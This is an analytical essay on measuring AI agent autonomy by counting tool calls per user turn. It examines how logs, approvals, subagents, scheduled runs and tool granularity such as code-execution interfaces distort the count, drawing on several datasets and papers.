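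Evaluators can also assess autonomy without observing the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and danger of running it on real tasks. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check but object that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which is about supply chains, instead combines how often an agent takes the initiative with how far it controls decisions. It recommends tracking the result while the agent runs, because new tasks can push a system outside the range its developers intended.

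### Problems with the other measures

Duration depends on speed, which is one argument for counting calls instead. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, and subagents working at the same time also shorten a turn. Waiting makes a turn longer. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was checking something every ten minutes without producing any output. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which measures response times in agent logs, includes waits for tools but not the time the human takes to reply.

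One way around this is to exclude idle time. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how much organisations gain from AI, uses a weighted sum of the steps an agent takes without user intervention and the hours it is actively running. It then takes the logarithm of that sum, so at high levels each doubling of activity adds about the same amount to the score. This is a compromise between the two views, but it still can't distinguish 30 hard decisions from 30 routine file reads.

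Jellyfish classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. By this measure, supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for duration and in 83% of the longest turns. The definition itself produces part of this difference. One minute of activity is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute turn, so long turns would tend to look less supervised even if people put the same effort into every turn.

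Approval figures depend heavily on the product's settings. When Anthropic collected its auto-approval data, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some of the increase with experience may have come from users eventually changing that setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the default changed on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now reviews each action instead, unless the user has chosen otherwise. A chart of manual approvals would show a sharp drop at that date, even though many users had not decided to trust the agent more.

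Manual approval can be close to meaningless. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent operates at a higher level of autonomy than its settings imply. It recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice a harmless but incorrect proposal planted as a test.

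The scores for single calls avoid these problems but rely on a model's judgement. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each point on the scale, so that it could account for unanticipated circumstances. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare actions and puts little weight on any single value. Its researchers can't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, and they can't tell whether a trade was real or part of a test. A newer model might also score the same calls differently, which would make it risky to compare results over several years. Counts of calls stay comparable as long as the counting rules don't change.

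### The remaining points of disagreement

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed separate measurements of how much AI research and development AI performs and how well people oversee agents' actions. Separating them makes sense because an agent can do a lot of work under close supervision or very little work with no supervision.

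Supporters and critics of the measure still disagree about what to count. Calls are easier to log than human involvement, but it isn't obvious how to treat subagents, approvals and software-generated messages. They also disagree about why the count changes. Supporters attribute much of the growth in run length to trust and ambition, while critics can point to tool design, parallel calls and the harness.

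Another objection is that the number of tool calls doesn't show who makes the decisions. During a long run, an agent may make many choices that the person left open, or it may carry out choices the person had already made. For this reason, Anthropic later studied decisions directly in about 400,000 sessions. The number of calls also doesn't measure what gets done, since an agent can make hundreds of them without supervision and still leave the task unfinished.

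## What counts as one call and as one human message

Anyone who calculates calls per user turn has to decide what counts as a call and what counts as a human message. Logs aren't enough to decide either, because companies keep them for billing, debugging and running tools. Two logs of the same session can give different totals.

### What each log records

Anthropic's API returns a model's response as a list of blocks. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a `tool_use` block as a request that the developer's software must carry out, and a `server_tool_use` block as a request for a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers. In one example, a user asks for a company's top five customers, and Claude writes a short program that runs on Anthropic's servers and queries the developer's database. The response therefore contains one block of each kind, which is one call if you count only `tool_use`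 blocks and two if you count both.

OpenAI uses the term "function call" inconsistently, which can lead to miscounts. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives "tool calling" as another name for the same thing, but *Cancel a response*, a page of its API reference, lists function calls as only one of three categories of tool. The others are built-in tools, such as web search, and connections to outside systems. A count of function calls therefore leaves out every search that OpenAI runs itself. Calls to OpenAI's code interpreter also have their own record type, and OpenAI sends separate events when such a call is in progress, when the code is running and when the call is complete, so a script that counted events would count each of these calls three times.

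Google's Gemini API uses function calls of the same basic kind, which the developer's application runs.

Many of the outside connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any agent use any tool whose server follows it. In the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call is a `tools/call` request with an ID, the tool's name and its arguments. The harness sends this request to the server that provides the tool. The server doesn't need to receive the user's messages, and because the protocol has no sessions, it can't treat two requests as related by default. To keep track of a basket, a shopping tool has to return a basket number that the model includes in later calls. The operator of an MCP server can therefore count calls accurately without knowing how many user turns they came from.

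OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, has almost the same gap. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an `execute_tool` record for each tool run, with the tool's name, an ID if there is one, and the type of any error. Applications often run tools directly, and those calls are missing from the log unless automatic logging or the developer records them. Separate logging for MCP may also record the same call a second time. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and responses because they can be large and sensitive, so a default log can be used to count tool calls but not user turns.

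### Failed, denied and retried calls

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, the request itself is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist. In the other, the request is valid but the tool reports a problem, such as a departure date in the past. The result then includes an error flag and an explanation so that the model can correct the date and try again.

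An agent that books a flight on its second attempt has made two calls without help but has booked only one flight. Both calls matter when measuring how long the agent worked without direction, but only the second matters when counting completed actions. A command that runs a test suite and reports three failing tests is still a successful call, because the command itself worked.

When a person denies a call, Anthropic's harness sends the model a rejection as the tool's result, and the model typically tries something else or reports that it can't proceed. The denied request is still in the model's response, so a count of requests includes it, but a count of executions should leave it out because the tool never ran.

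Counting denied requests can make an agent look more autonomous when a person supervises it more closely. Suppose a task takes ten calls when nobody intervenes. If a person denies three of them and the agent replaces each with an acceptable alternative, the log contains 13 calls after one human message.

Retries are ambiguous because either the model or the software can make them. If the model repeats a call after receiving an error, its responses contain two requests. If the software resends the call automatically, the model has made only one request, but the software has tried to run the tool twice.

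MCP's July 2026 revision introduced a case of the second kind. Sometimes a tool needs something only the user has, such as a choice or a credential. MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the server used to get it by sending its own request to the harness during the call. Now the server returns a list of what it needs, and the harness obtains the information and sends `tools/call` again with a new ID. The model called the tool once, but the server received two requests. An operator who charts these requests could see a rise after the update even if people used the tool as before.

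Limits on tool calls can also hide attempted calls. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of calls to built-in tools in a response, and the API ignores further attempts. With a cap of ten, a response could contain ten searches plus several function calls, which don't count toward the cap, but an eleventh search would not run.

### Searches that the vendor runs

Some usage records count what the vendor charges for. OpenAI's record of web searches includes billable searches but excludes discounted ones and actions such as opening a page. An agent that makes one billable search and opens five of the results has taken six actions, but the record shows one.

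Leaving out web searches and page fetches hardly matters for coding agents, since they make up only 0.3% of the tool calls in SWE-chat. It matters much more for research agents. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents 1,170 synthetic logs in which an agent searches the scientific literature and develops research ideas. Web searches and page retrieval account for 36.5% of its 122,154 calls, and leaving them out would lower the average from 104.4 calls per log to 66.3. A comparison between two research agents could therefore be badly misleading if one used the vendor's search tool and the other used the developer's own.

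### Bookkeeping, questions and subagents

Baumann and colleagues sort all 1,996,558 tool calls in SWE-chat by type. Combining some of their categories gives this breakdown:

| Type of call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Shell commands, other than Git and text search | 35.4% |
| Editing and writing files | 16.3% |
| Reading files | 14.7% |
| Git and GitHub commands | 10.5% |
| Searching for text or file names | 8.4% |
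| Subagents and task tracking | 5.7% |
| Tools from MCP servers | 1.4% |
| Finding and loading other tools | 0.6% |
| Asking the user a question | 0.4% |
| Updating a to-do list (`TodoWrite`) | 0.4% |
| Loading a skill (a set of saved instructions) | 0.4% |
| Web searches and page fetches | 0.3% |
| Entering or leaving planning mode | 0.2% |
| Other | 5.3% |

Most of these calls act on code or inspect it, but the shell category also includes `sleep`, a command that only waits.

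The share of calls that are bookkeeping is uncertain, because newer task-tracking tools are counted in the same row as the calls that start subagents. `TodoWrite` makes up 0.4% of calls, but if nearly everything in that row were task tracking, bookkeeping would be about 6%. The share also varies by model because Anthropic gives some models its task-tracking tools only if the developer opts in, so switching models can change the number of calls for the same job.

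Excluding bookkeeping calls makes little difference for SWE-chat as a whole. Removing the rows for subagents and task tracking, finding tools, questions, to-do lists, skills and planning mode cuts about 152,000 calls, or 7.6% of the total, and lowers the average from 8.7 calls per prompt to 8.1. Bookkeeping can't explain much of the difference between two products unless one of them makes far more of these calls than the agents in SWE-chat do.

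Questions are rarer, but they affect both the call count and the turn count. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, needs to know which of two date formats to use, and makes ten more calls after the person answers. If it asks in plain text, the loop ends and the answer starts a new user turn. That gives 20 calls in two user turns, or 10 per turn. If it uses a question tool, the question counts as a call and the answer is returned as its result. That gives 21 calls in one user turn, even though the person made the same decision at the same point.

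Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions. Baumann and colleagues don't end a turn when the agent uses it, because they define a turn as complete only when the agent gives a response. SWE-chat contains 8,601 of these questions. If every one received an answer, counting the answers as human messages and leaving the questions out of the calls would lower the average from 8.7 to 8.4 calls per turn. The effect would be larger for an agent that asked more often. It would also vary by task, since agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the prompt was about writing code and in 2.7% when it was about understanding or testing code.

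Subagents can change the result far more. Suppose a person sends one message, and the first agent makes ten calls, one of which starts a subagent that makes 40 of its own. The main conversation has 10 calls per user turn, while the total is 50. Treating the subagent's conversation as a separate session wrongly gives 25, because it counts the first agent's instructions to the subagent as a second human message. The total of 50 is the better measure of how much activity followed from the person's request, while 10 is the better measure of how often the main agent received a result and chose what to do next.

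SWE-chat includes transcripts of subagents where the product supplies them, but the table of call types doesn't separate a subagent's calls from those of the agent that started it.

### Reused call IDs

To apply a counting rule that depends on a call's outcome, such as leaving out failures, you have to match each result to its call. Logs normally give both the same ID. Guo found IDs reused within a single log in 723 of the 1,170 logs, with 8,464 repeats in total and one ID on 36 different calls. The IDs only had to be unique within one response.

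A program can easily match a result to the wrong call when a session reuses IDs. For example, an agent might read a file early in a session under the ID `call_1` and much later run the tests under the same ID. A program that builds one list of IDs for the whole session may keep only the later entry and label the file's contents as test output. The program doesn't crash, and the total number of calls may still be correct. But if the tests failed to start, a rule that excludes failed calls could remove the file read instead of the test run.

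A program that counted distinct IDs within each log would also get the total wrong, because it would miss all 8,464 repeats and report about 113,700 calls, 6.9% too few. Eleven calls in the dataset have no tool name, so a count that sorted calls by tool could leave them out.

Guo avoided the mismatches by matching each result only to calls in the response immediately before it, which left no result unmatched. Because one harness produced most of these logs, the rate of reuse is weak evidence about other agents. Reuse is still easy to check for before trusting a breakdown of calls by tool or outcome.

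### Messages that no person wrote

The denominator is the number of human messages. The APIs label each message with a role, but the "user" role covers more than what a person types. Anthropic's API accepts tool results under that role, and its developer toolkit emits a `UserMessage` after each tool execution. Counting all of these as human messages would give a ratio of about one for almost any session, however long the agent had worked alone.

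For ordinary calls, Anthropic allows text after the tool results, so one message can contain both a tool's output and a new instruction from a person. Discarding every message that contains a tool result can therefore miss human instructions. Counting them correctly requires checking each message's contents as well as its role.

Harnesses also insert their own text, such as reminders and notices. In the *TraceDance* sessions, counting these as human messages lowers the average from 9.0 calls per message to 6.7.

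Baumann and colleagues removed similar text when they grouped SWE-chat's prompts by topic. They took out system-inserted messages, notices that the user had interrupted the agent, and commands that load skills. They also dropped duplicates, prompts in languages other than English, and prompts that were under 30 or over 1,500 characters long after code was stripped out. About 62,700 of the 229,000 prompts remained. Dividing the calls by this smaller number would give about 32 calls per prompt instead of 8.7. The filters were for finding topics and shouldn't be used to count user turns, because a researcher who borrowed a cleaned set of prompts from another analysis could nearly quadruple the result.

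The minimum length is especially risky because it removes "undo that", a clear example of human control, along with "continue", which gives the agent no new direction.

Whether "continue" should count as a human message depends on why the agent stopped. Suppose a product pauses after every ten calls, and the person types "continue" twice during a job of 30 calls. Counting all three messages gives 10 calls per user turn, and leaving out the two "continue" messages gives 30. If the pauses come from a limit in the product, 30 is closer to what the person delegated. If the person read the work at each pause before typing "continue", 10 is closer, though the log may well be the same in both cases.

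Messages that people send while the agent is working raise a different problem, because the agent hasn't stopped. Suppose a person sends "use the staging server" and it reaches the model after the 12th of 30 calls. This counts as two turns, of 12 and 18 calls, if a turn ends at the next human message, but as one turn of 30 if it lasts until the agent responds without a tool call. The first definition seems better for measuring autonomy, since the person gave new direction. The software can also determine where a turn ends. If Anthropic's loop reaches its step limit while a message is still waiting, the message stays in the queue and starts a new run.

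### Approvals

Approvals create the largest gap between the count and what people usually mean by autonomy. Suppose two people each ask an agent to clean up a database, and each agent makes 20 calls. One person sets the harness to ask before every call, then reads and approves each command. The other leaves the agent to run unattended. Because an approval doesn't begin a new user turn, both sessions score 20 calls per user turn, and the longest run is 20 in each.

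In OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling*, an approval policy can pause a running program until someone approves a call to an MCP tool. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of that check to the application. OpenTelemetry's standard fields for an `execute_tool` record don't include whether anyone approved the call, or who did.

One could treat each approval as a human message. The supervised session would then score 20 calls to 21 human inputs, or 0.95, and the unsupervised one would still score 20. That separates the two people, but it creates a new problem. If a person approves every one of *k* calls after a single message, then:

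$$\text{calls per human input} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This measure is always just below one. A job of 20 calls scores 0.95 and a job of 200 scores 0.995, so the score no longer shows how long the job was. It also gives a careless click the same weight as a paragraph of instructions, which is a problem when users approve nearly every request from the harness.

It is better to leave approvals out of the ratio and report them next to it. Readers can then tell a session with "twenty calls per user turn, all approved by a person" from one with "twenty calls per user turn, none approved by a person." This requires the harness to save each approval with its call and record whether it came from a click, a standing rule or an automated check.

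### Runs that start without a person

The ratio is undefined for any agent that receives no human messages and instead starts on a timer or when a program detects an event, such as a new bug report. The ratio is also undefined for the health checks in Anthropic's sample.

The usual ways of handling this give very different averages. Suppose a company's staff send 100 messages to a coding agent in a month, and each message leads to 8 calls. Another agent checks the company's servers every night and makes 100 calls each time, or 3,000 over 30 nights.

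- Leaving out the nightly agent gives 800 calls for 100 messages, or 8 per user turn.
- Adding its calls but no messages gives 3,800 calls for 100 messages, or 38.
- Treating each scheduled start as a message gives 3,800 calls for 130 messages, or about 29.

Only the first figure describes what happens when a person at this company writes to an agent. The second is meaningless as an average because most of the calls in it didn't result from any message. The third is a reasonable measure of calls per run, but its name should no longer include "user". It would be clearer to report scheduled runs separately, as calls per run.

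The same issue is harder to notice in synthetic data. Every log in *IdeaTrail* has exactly one message under the user's role, and Guo's software wrote it. The dataset averages 104.4 calls per user message, even though no person was waiting for the results. Baumann and colleagues exclude data that appears to come from bots. This keeps most such cases out of their analysis, but it also means that SWE-chat can't be used to estimate how common unprompted runs are.

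### One log under four rules

In the following invented log, a developer wants to upgrade a date-handling library, and the agent does most of the work in one session.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person asks the agent to upgrade the library and fix whatever breaks |
| 2 | The agent writes a to-do list with a tool |
| 3 | The agent searches the web with a tool that runs on the vendor's servers |
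| 4 | The agent asks to install the newest version, and the person denies it |
| 5 | The agent asks to install an older version, and the person approves it |
| 6 | The agent runs the tests, and the command times out |
| 7 | The agent runs the tests again, and two fail |
| 8 | The agent uses a question tool to ask which date format to keep, and the person picks one |
| 9 | The agent starts a subagent, which makes six calls to update old code |
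| 10 | While the agent is working, the person types "keep the old tests too" |
| 11 | The agent edits a test file |
| 12 | The harness inserts a reminder under the user's role |
| 13 | The agent runs the tests, which pass, and then reports back in plain text |
| 14 | The person types "continue" |
| 15 | The agent commits the change |

The main agent makes 11 calls, in events 2 to 9 and in events 11, 13 and 15. Four people who analyse the log might reasonably use different rules:

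- **Everything in the main log.** Count all 11 calls, and every text message under the user's role, including the harness's reminder.
- **Typed messages.** Count all 11 calls, but only the three messages that the person typed.
- **All agents, completed runs.** Add the subagent's six calls, and count only the two messages that arrived when the agent was idle.
- **Completed actions, all human input.** Count only the main agent's calls that ran on the developer's machine and returned a result, leaving out the to-do list, the question and the call that started the subagent. Count the three typed messages along with the denial, the approval and the answer to the question.

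| Rule | Calls | Human messages or inputs | Ratio | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the main log | 11 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Typed messages | 11 | 3 | 3.7 | 8 |
| All agents, completed runs | 17 | 2 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Completed actions, all human input | 5 | 6 | 0.8 | 2 |

The highest ratio is about ten times the lowest, for the same agent and the same person on the same afternoon. The ratio is unlikely to vary this much in real datasets, because I included nearly every disputed case in these 15 events.

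The denominator needs the most care, because people send far fewer messages than agents make calls. Under the rule that counts typed messages, one extra call would raise the ratio from 3.7 to 4.0, but one extra message would lower it to 2.8. The longest run also depends on the counting rules, doubling from 8 to 16 when the analyst adds the subagent's calls and ignores the message typed at event 10. Anthropic's staff study reported an increase of about that size over six months, so such a trend is only convincing if the counting rules stayed the same throughout.

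## How tool granularity changes the count for the same work

The same job can take different numbers of tool calls, even under the same counting rules, because one call can do a little or a lot. An agent asked to change one setting in 20 files can get the same result with 20 calls that each edit one file, or with one call that runs a command to edit them all.

The amount of work that one call can do is the tool's granularity. To see how it affects the count, take a "basic operation" to be something like one file read, one search, one edit or one program run. Then:

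$$\text{calls per user turn} = \frac{\text{basic operations per user turn}}{\text{basic operations per call}}$$

The number of tool calls per user turn equals the number of operations per turn divided by the number of operations per call. Suppose an agent carries out 24 operations per turn, two per call, which makes 12 calls. The count rises to 24 if the agent does 48 operations at two per call, or if it does the original 24 one at a time. You can't tell from the count alone whether the agent did more work or split the same work into more calls.

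### Six sets of tools for the same bugs

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested how much this matters by changing an agent's tools while keeping what it could do nearly the same. They took 65 issues, mostly reports of bugs, from 25 software projects in SWE-bench Live, a benchmark that checks each fix with tests the agent can't see. The agents worked with six sets of tools:

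| Setup | What the agent could call |
|---|---|
| Shell only | A general-purpose command line |
| Small tools | The shell, plus separate tools to search, view part of a file, replace text and create a file |
| Plain-language search | The shell, plus a subagent that looks for relevant code when given a written query |
| Python only | Blocks of Python code |
| Hypothesis tracker | The shell, plus a tool for recording guesses about the bug |
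| Scratchpad | The shell, plus a tool for writing notes |

Three models attempted every issue ten times with each setup, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model fixed the issue in a broadly similar share of attempts across the six setups. A step in this study is one action and its output, so steps can stand in for tool calls.

The number of steps differed a great deal. These are the averages when Python replaced the shell:

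| Model | Steps with the shell | Steps with Python | Change in steps | Change in text returned by the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | −40% | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | −28% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | −31% | −12% |

The paper's abstract gives a 41.6% reduction, slightly more than any of these averages imply. The agents received about as much total output with Python as with the shell, but in fewer, larger pieces. For Qwen3Coder, the average step returned 230 tokens with the shell and 410 with Python.

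Each run started from one issue description, and no person wrote to the agent after that, so each run would be a single user turn in a usage log. Calls per user turn would have fallen by 28% to 40%, even though the instructions were the same and nobody supervised the agent in either case. Xu and colleagues were studying tool design and don't assess measures of autonomy, but their result is a serious problem for anyone who compares the count across products with different tools.

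The researchers checked 100 of the Python actions by hand to see whether Python let the agents do things they couldn't do before. Of these, 89 matched operations available in the shell, and 8 were test scripts of a kind that agents with only a shell also write and run. The other 3 were broken code with no clear purpose.

The agents may not have done exactly the same work. With the shell, Sonnet 4.5 often rewrote a whole file several times in a row before running it. With Python, it did this much less and generated a third less text. If we use the text returned by the tools as a rough measure of work, about a third of Sonnet's drop in steps came from doing less work and two thirds from doing more per step. Qwen3Coder also became less reliable. The chance that five attempts at the same issue would all succeed fell from 4.6% to 1.6%.

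The effect also varied widely by type of task. In further tests with the two open models, Python saved Qwen3Coder an average of 40 steps when adding a feature but only 7 when debugging from an error report. For Kimi K2.5, the savings were 25 and 9. No single multiplier can therefore convert a Python agent's count into a shell agent's.

### Why small tools lengthen some runs and shorten others

The setup with small tools might be expected to increase the count for every model, since each tool does only one thing. It did so for two of the three:

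| Model | Operations per shell step | Steps with the shell only | Steps with small tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 | 43 | −33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 | 80 | +8% |

(The paper's averages for the shell are lower here than in its comparison with Python, so the figures are only comparable within each table.)

A model can search for a function, print the lines around it and run a test in one shell command. Xu and colleagues split each command into its parts to estimate how often the models combined operations this way, and the first column gives the results. Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so fairly often. When they used the separate tools for searching and viewing, work that had fitted into one step took two or more.

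Qwen3Coder already ran mostly one operation at a time, so it had little to split into separate calls. It also made fewer mistakes with the small tools, with broken edits falling from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Preventing these errors probably shortened its runs, because an agent that breaks a file needs extra steps to find and repair the damage.

The increases for the two stronger models are surprisingly small. If the small tools had split every combined command completely, steps would have risen by 40% for Kimi K2.5 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that both models could still combine commands in the shell.

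Among Anthropic's staff, the average longest run of tool calls rose by 116% in six months. Splitting up commands that contain 1.5 operations each can add at most 50%, so that alone would not explain the rise. Other changes in tool design could have a larger effect. If one product's tool reads a 2,000-line file all at once and another's shows 100 lines at a time, reading the whole file takes one call in the first and 20 in the second.

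Two models with identical tools can also differ in how much work they do per call. In the shell-only runs, the estimated operations add up to about 88 per run for Qwen3Coder and 116 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet carried out 31% more operations but took only 4% more steps, 80 against 77. Comparing the two models by number of calls would make them seem about equally active.

### Many operations in one script

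In a *code-execution interface* such as the Python setup, the model writes a program that performs many operations, and the log may show a single call. Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced the general-purpose version, CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). They built on earlier systems in which language models wrote code to control robots and game characters.

An agent that runs two tools on each of ten inputs makes 20 ordinary calls. With a program that loops through the inputs and passes the first tool's output to the second, it needs only one call.

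Wang and colleagues compared tool calls written as code with calls in JSON on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, took an average of 5.5 steps with code and 7.6 with JSON. It also solved more of the tasks with code, 74% against 52%. Failures raised the averages because an agent that hadn't found the answer could continue for up to ten steps. If every failed attempt reached that limit, the successful ones took about 4.0 steps with code and 5.4 with JSON, so failures don't account for the whole difference.

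*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sequences of dependent calls, where each call needs the result of the one before. Normally, a sequence of *k* such calls takes *k* steps, and the model reads every result. With HyperTool, the model writes one block of code that calls the first tool, stores its result, passes it to the second tool, and so on. Only the final result goes back to the model, so the model makes one call instead of *k*.

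In one HyperTool example, the agent has to find a café in Singapore whose driving time from one building is as close as possible to its walking time from another. The step-by-step version makes nine tool calls: two to find the buildings' coordinates, three to search for places and four to get travel times. In the HyperTool version, a single block gets the driving and walking times for all the candidate cafés, calculates the differences and sorts the list, so the model never has to read the separate lists of times.

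Du and colleagues tell the model not to combine calls in one block if it needs to interpret one result before choosing the next step. About 44% of the blocks contained only one call. The reduction in visible calls therefore depends on how much of a task the model can plan in advance.

They also report how many tools actually ran, which most usage data leaves out. The figures below are averages per task for the same small model, Qwen3-8B, after training on each way of calling tools:

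| Way of calling tools | Tools run | Visible calls | Tools run per visible call | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 26.9 | 26.9 | 1.0 | 21% |
| HyperTool | 47.6 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 33% |

The HyperTool agent made 23% fewer visible calls but ran 77% more tools, which shows that the call count can fall while the agent's activity rises. The agent also answered more questions correctly, so this isn't a comparison of identical work.

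A product may switch to code-based tool calls and to a new model at the same time, because some models handle code-based calls badly. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same functions through JSON calls and through scripts. Eleven were at least as accurate with scripts, including the three GPT-5.6 models and all five Claude models tested. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate with scripts, mainly because they wrote line breaks in a way that made longer scripts fail. A company waiting for a model that writes reliable scripts might adopt that model and the code interface in the same release. Its calls per user turn could then fall sharply, and people could easily attribute the drop to the model instead of the interface.

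### Which calls in a script stay visible

Whether a script reduces the logged count depends on where it runs. Anthropic gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their expense budgets. If Claude calls the lookup tool directly, it makes 20 calls and reads thousands of expense items. With programmatic tool calling, Anthropic's version of the code-execution interface, the process is as follows:

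1. Claude writes a Python program that looks up all the employees and compares their spending with their limits.
2. The program starts running in an isolated container on Anthropic's servers.
3. When the program reaches a lookup, it pauses, and the API sends the request to the developer's software.
4. The developer's software returns the expenses to the program, which continues. Claude doesn't see them.
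5. After the last lookup, the program returns only the employees who exceeded their limits, and Claude reads that short list.

As in the earlier example of the top five customers, the program and the lookups all appear in the API's responses. Each lookup also has a field called `caller`, which shows that a program made the call and gives the ID of that program's run. Depending on what an analyst counts, the same check can give very different totals:

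| What the analyst counts | Direct calls | Calls from a program |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the lookup tool | 20 | 20 |
| All tool calls, including the program | 20 | 21 |
| Calls that Claude issued itself | 20 | 1 |

The first two rows, which measure how much the agent did, barely change, but the number of times the model chose an action (last row) falls by 95%. A report could call any of these three counts "tool calls". Anthropic counts each lookup separately when it limits how many requests a customer can make.

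Counting API responses doesn't give the number of steps either. If the program makes its 20 lookups one after another, it pauses for each one, and the API returns a response at each pause. Claude writes nothing new between those pauses, so counting each response as a step would greatly overstate how often the model was involved.

Developers can also build the same system on their own machines. The program then calls the lookup function without going through Anthropic's API, so the API records only the call that delivered the program. The other 20 calls appear only if the developer's own software logs them. Two companies could therefore use the same model and program for the same check and report different counts, 21 calls at one and a single call at the other.

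Code can also reduce the number of calls an agent makes while waiting. In an engineering post on using code with the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic describes an agent that waits for a Slack message announcing that a deployment has finished. The agent can alternate between checking the channel and calling `sleep`, or it can write a loop that does both. If the message arrives on the 30th check, alternating takes 59 calls and the loop takes one. A long run of calls may therefore involve very little work.

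In Anthropic's managed version, a program can't call the tools for controlling a computer or a browser, or any tool that comes through Anthropic's MCP connector. If a company moved its expense lookup from its own software to that connector, Claude would have to go back to making the 20 calls directly, and the number of calls it issued would rise from 1 to 20.

Programmatic calling also brings little benefit when Claude has to think about each result before making the next call. In a customer-service benchmark where each turn involved one or two calls in sequence, Anthropic found that it left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. Developers therefore have a reason to use it for bulk lookups but not for short exchanges. Its effect on a company's average number of calls per turn would depend on how much of each the company does.

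### Composite tools

A developer can get a similar reduction by combining several tools into one, without letting the model write programs. *AgentSM* (Biswal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers questions by querying databases. The system looks for repeated sequences of tool calls in past runs and merges a sequence into a *composite tool* if it appears in a large enough share of them. For example, the agent often began by opening a file of background information and then reading the description of the database's tables, so the system merged these two calls into a single tool called `local_exploration`.

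On a sample of 75 questions, the agent averaged 20.8 steps without composite tools and 16.0 with them, a fall of 23%. Accuracy also rose, from 16% to 52%. Biswal and colleagues point out that long runs are more likely to hit the step limit before the agent finds an answer. The 23% fall therefore combines the effect of larger tools with the effect of getting stuck less often.

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of actions the model chose to the tool calls that resulted. Its agents can use single tools or "skills", which run a common sequence of tools as one action, and the system records every tool call inside a skill. The ratio averaged 0.845 for the paper's method, so 1,000 tool calls would count as 845 actions, or about 1.18 tool calls per action.

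The same ratio was 0.958 when the models had only been trained to imitate successful runs. Further training lowered it to 0.845, even though the models could already use skills. After that training, the models would show about 12% fewer actions for the same number of underlying tool calls. The difference came from how the models had learned to use their tools, which a list of the available tools would not show.

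The count can vary even more when an agent has tools of very different sizes. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAct*, built an agent that operates office software through mouse and keyboard actions, shell commands and MCP tools. In one task, it had to add a spreadsheet page showing the yearly percentage changes in three kinds of assets. It made four calls:

| Call | What it did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Started a helper that checked whether the spreadsheet was open, using up to 15 actions on the screen |
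| 2 | Read the document |
| 3 | Created a new page |
| 4 | Filled in the headings, the years and the formulas |

The last call filled 24 cells. With a tool that filled one cell at a time, the agent would have made 27 calls instead of four. Counting the helper's screen actions instead of the call that started it could also raise the total from four to as many as 18. The researchers count each of the helper's screen actions separately when they report how many steps the agent needs, which is the better choice for comparing the agent with others that work only through the screen.

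### Comparing counts over time

If a product's tools do the same amount of work per call in January and in June, a doubling of the count between those months means that the agent did twice as many operations per message. This is a good reason to trust a trend within one product more than a comparison between two. However, operations per call can change even when the list of tools doesn't.

To keep granularity fixed, a company would have to hold several things constant:

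- **The tools' limits and instructions.** A file reader that starts returning 2,000 lines instead of 200 keeps its name but needs fewer calls. New instructions that encourage the model to combine commands have the same effect.
- **The model, or at least its habits.** A shell accepts commands of any length, and the three models in the bug-fixing experiment put between 1.15 and 1.50 operations into each shell step.
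- **Anything the agent or its users can add.** An agent that can save working code as a reusable function may need ten calls for a job the first time and one call the next. Users may also connect new MCP servers or install skills.
- **The mix of tasks.** Larger tools shorten some kinds of work much more than others, so the average can change when people bring different tasks.

A company that releases new models every few months can't meet the second condition for long. Shell commands are the largest category of calls in SWE-chat, so models can vary a lot in how much they put into each call. Calls per prompt in that dataset rose during 2026. The rise understates how much more the agents did per prompt if newer models were combining more operations in each command, and overstates it if products were giving them smaller tools. Baumann and colleagues don't report operations per call, so we don't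 know which is closer to the truth.

Measuring granularity is more practical than keeping it constant. An analyst can sample calls from each period, split them into basic operations and publish the average number of operations per call next to the call count. This requires a rule for loops, because a line of code that reads 50 files is one operation as written and 50 as executed. Either rule can work if it is applied consistently. Counting executed operations is better for comparing a program with a series of direct calls, because 20 lookups then count as 20 in both cases.

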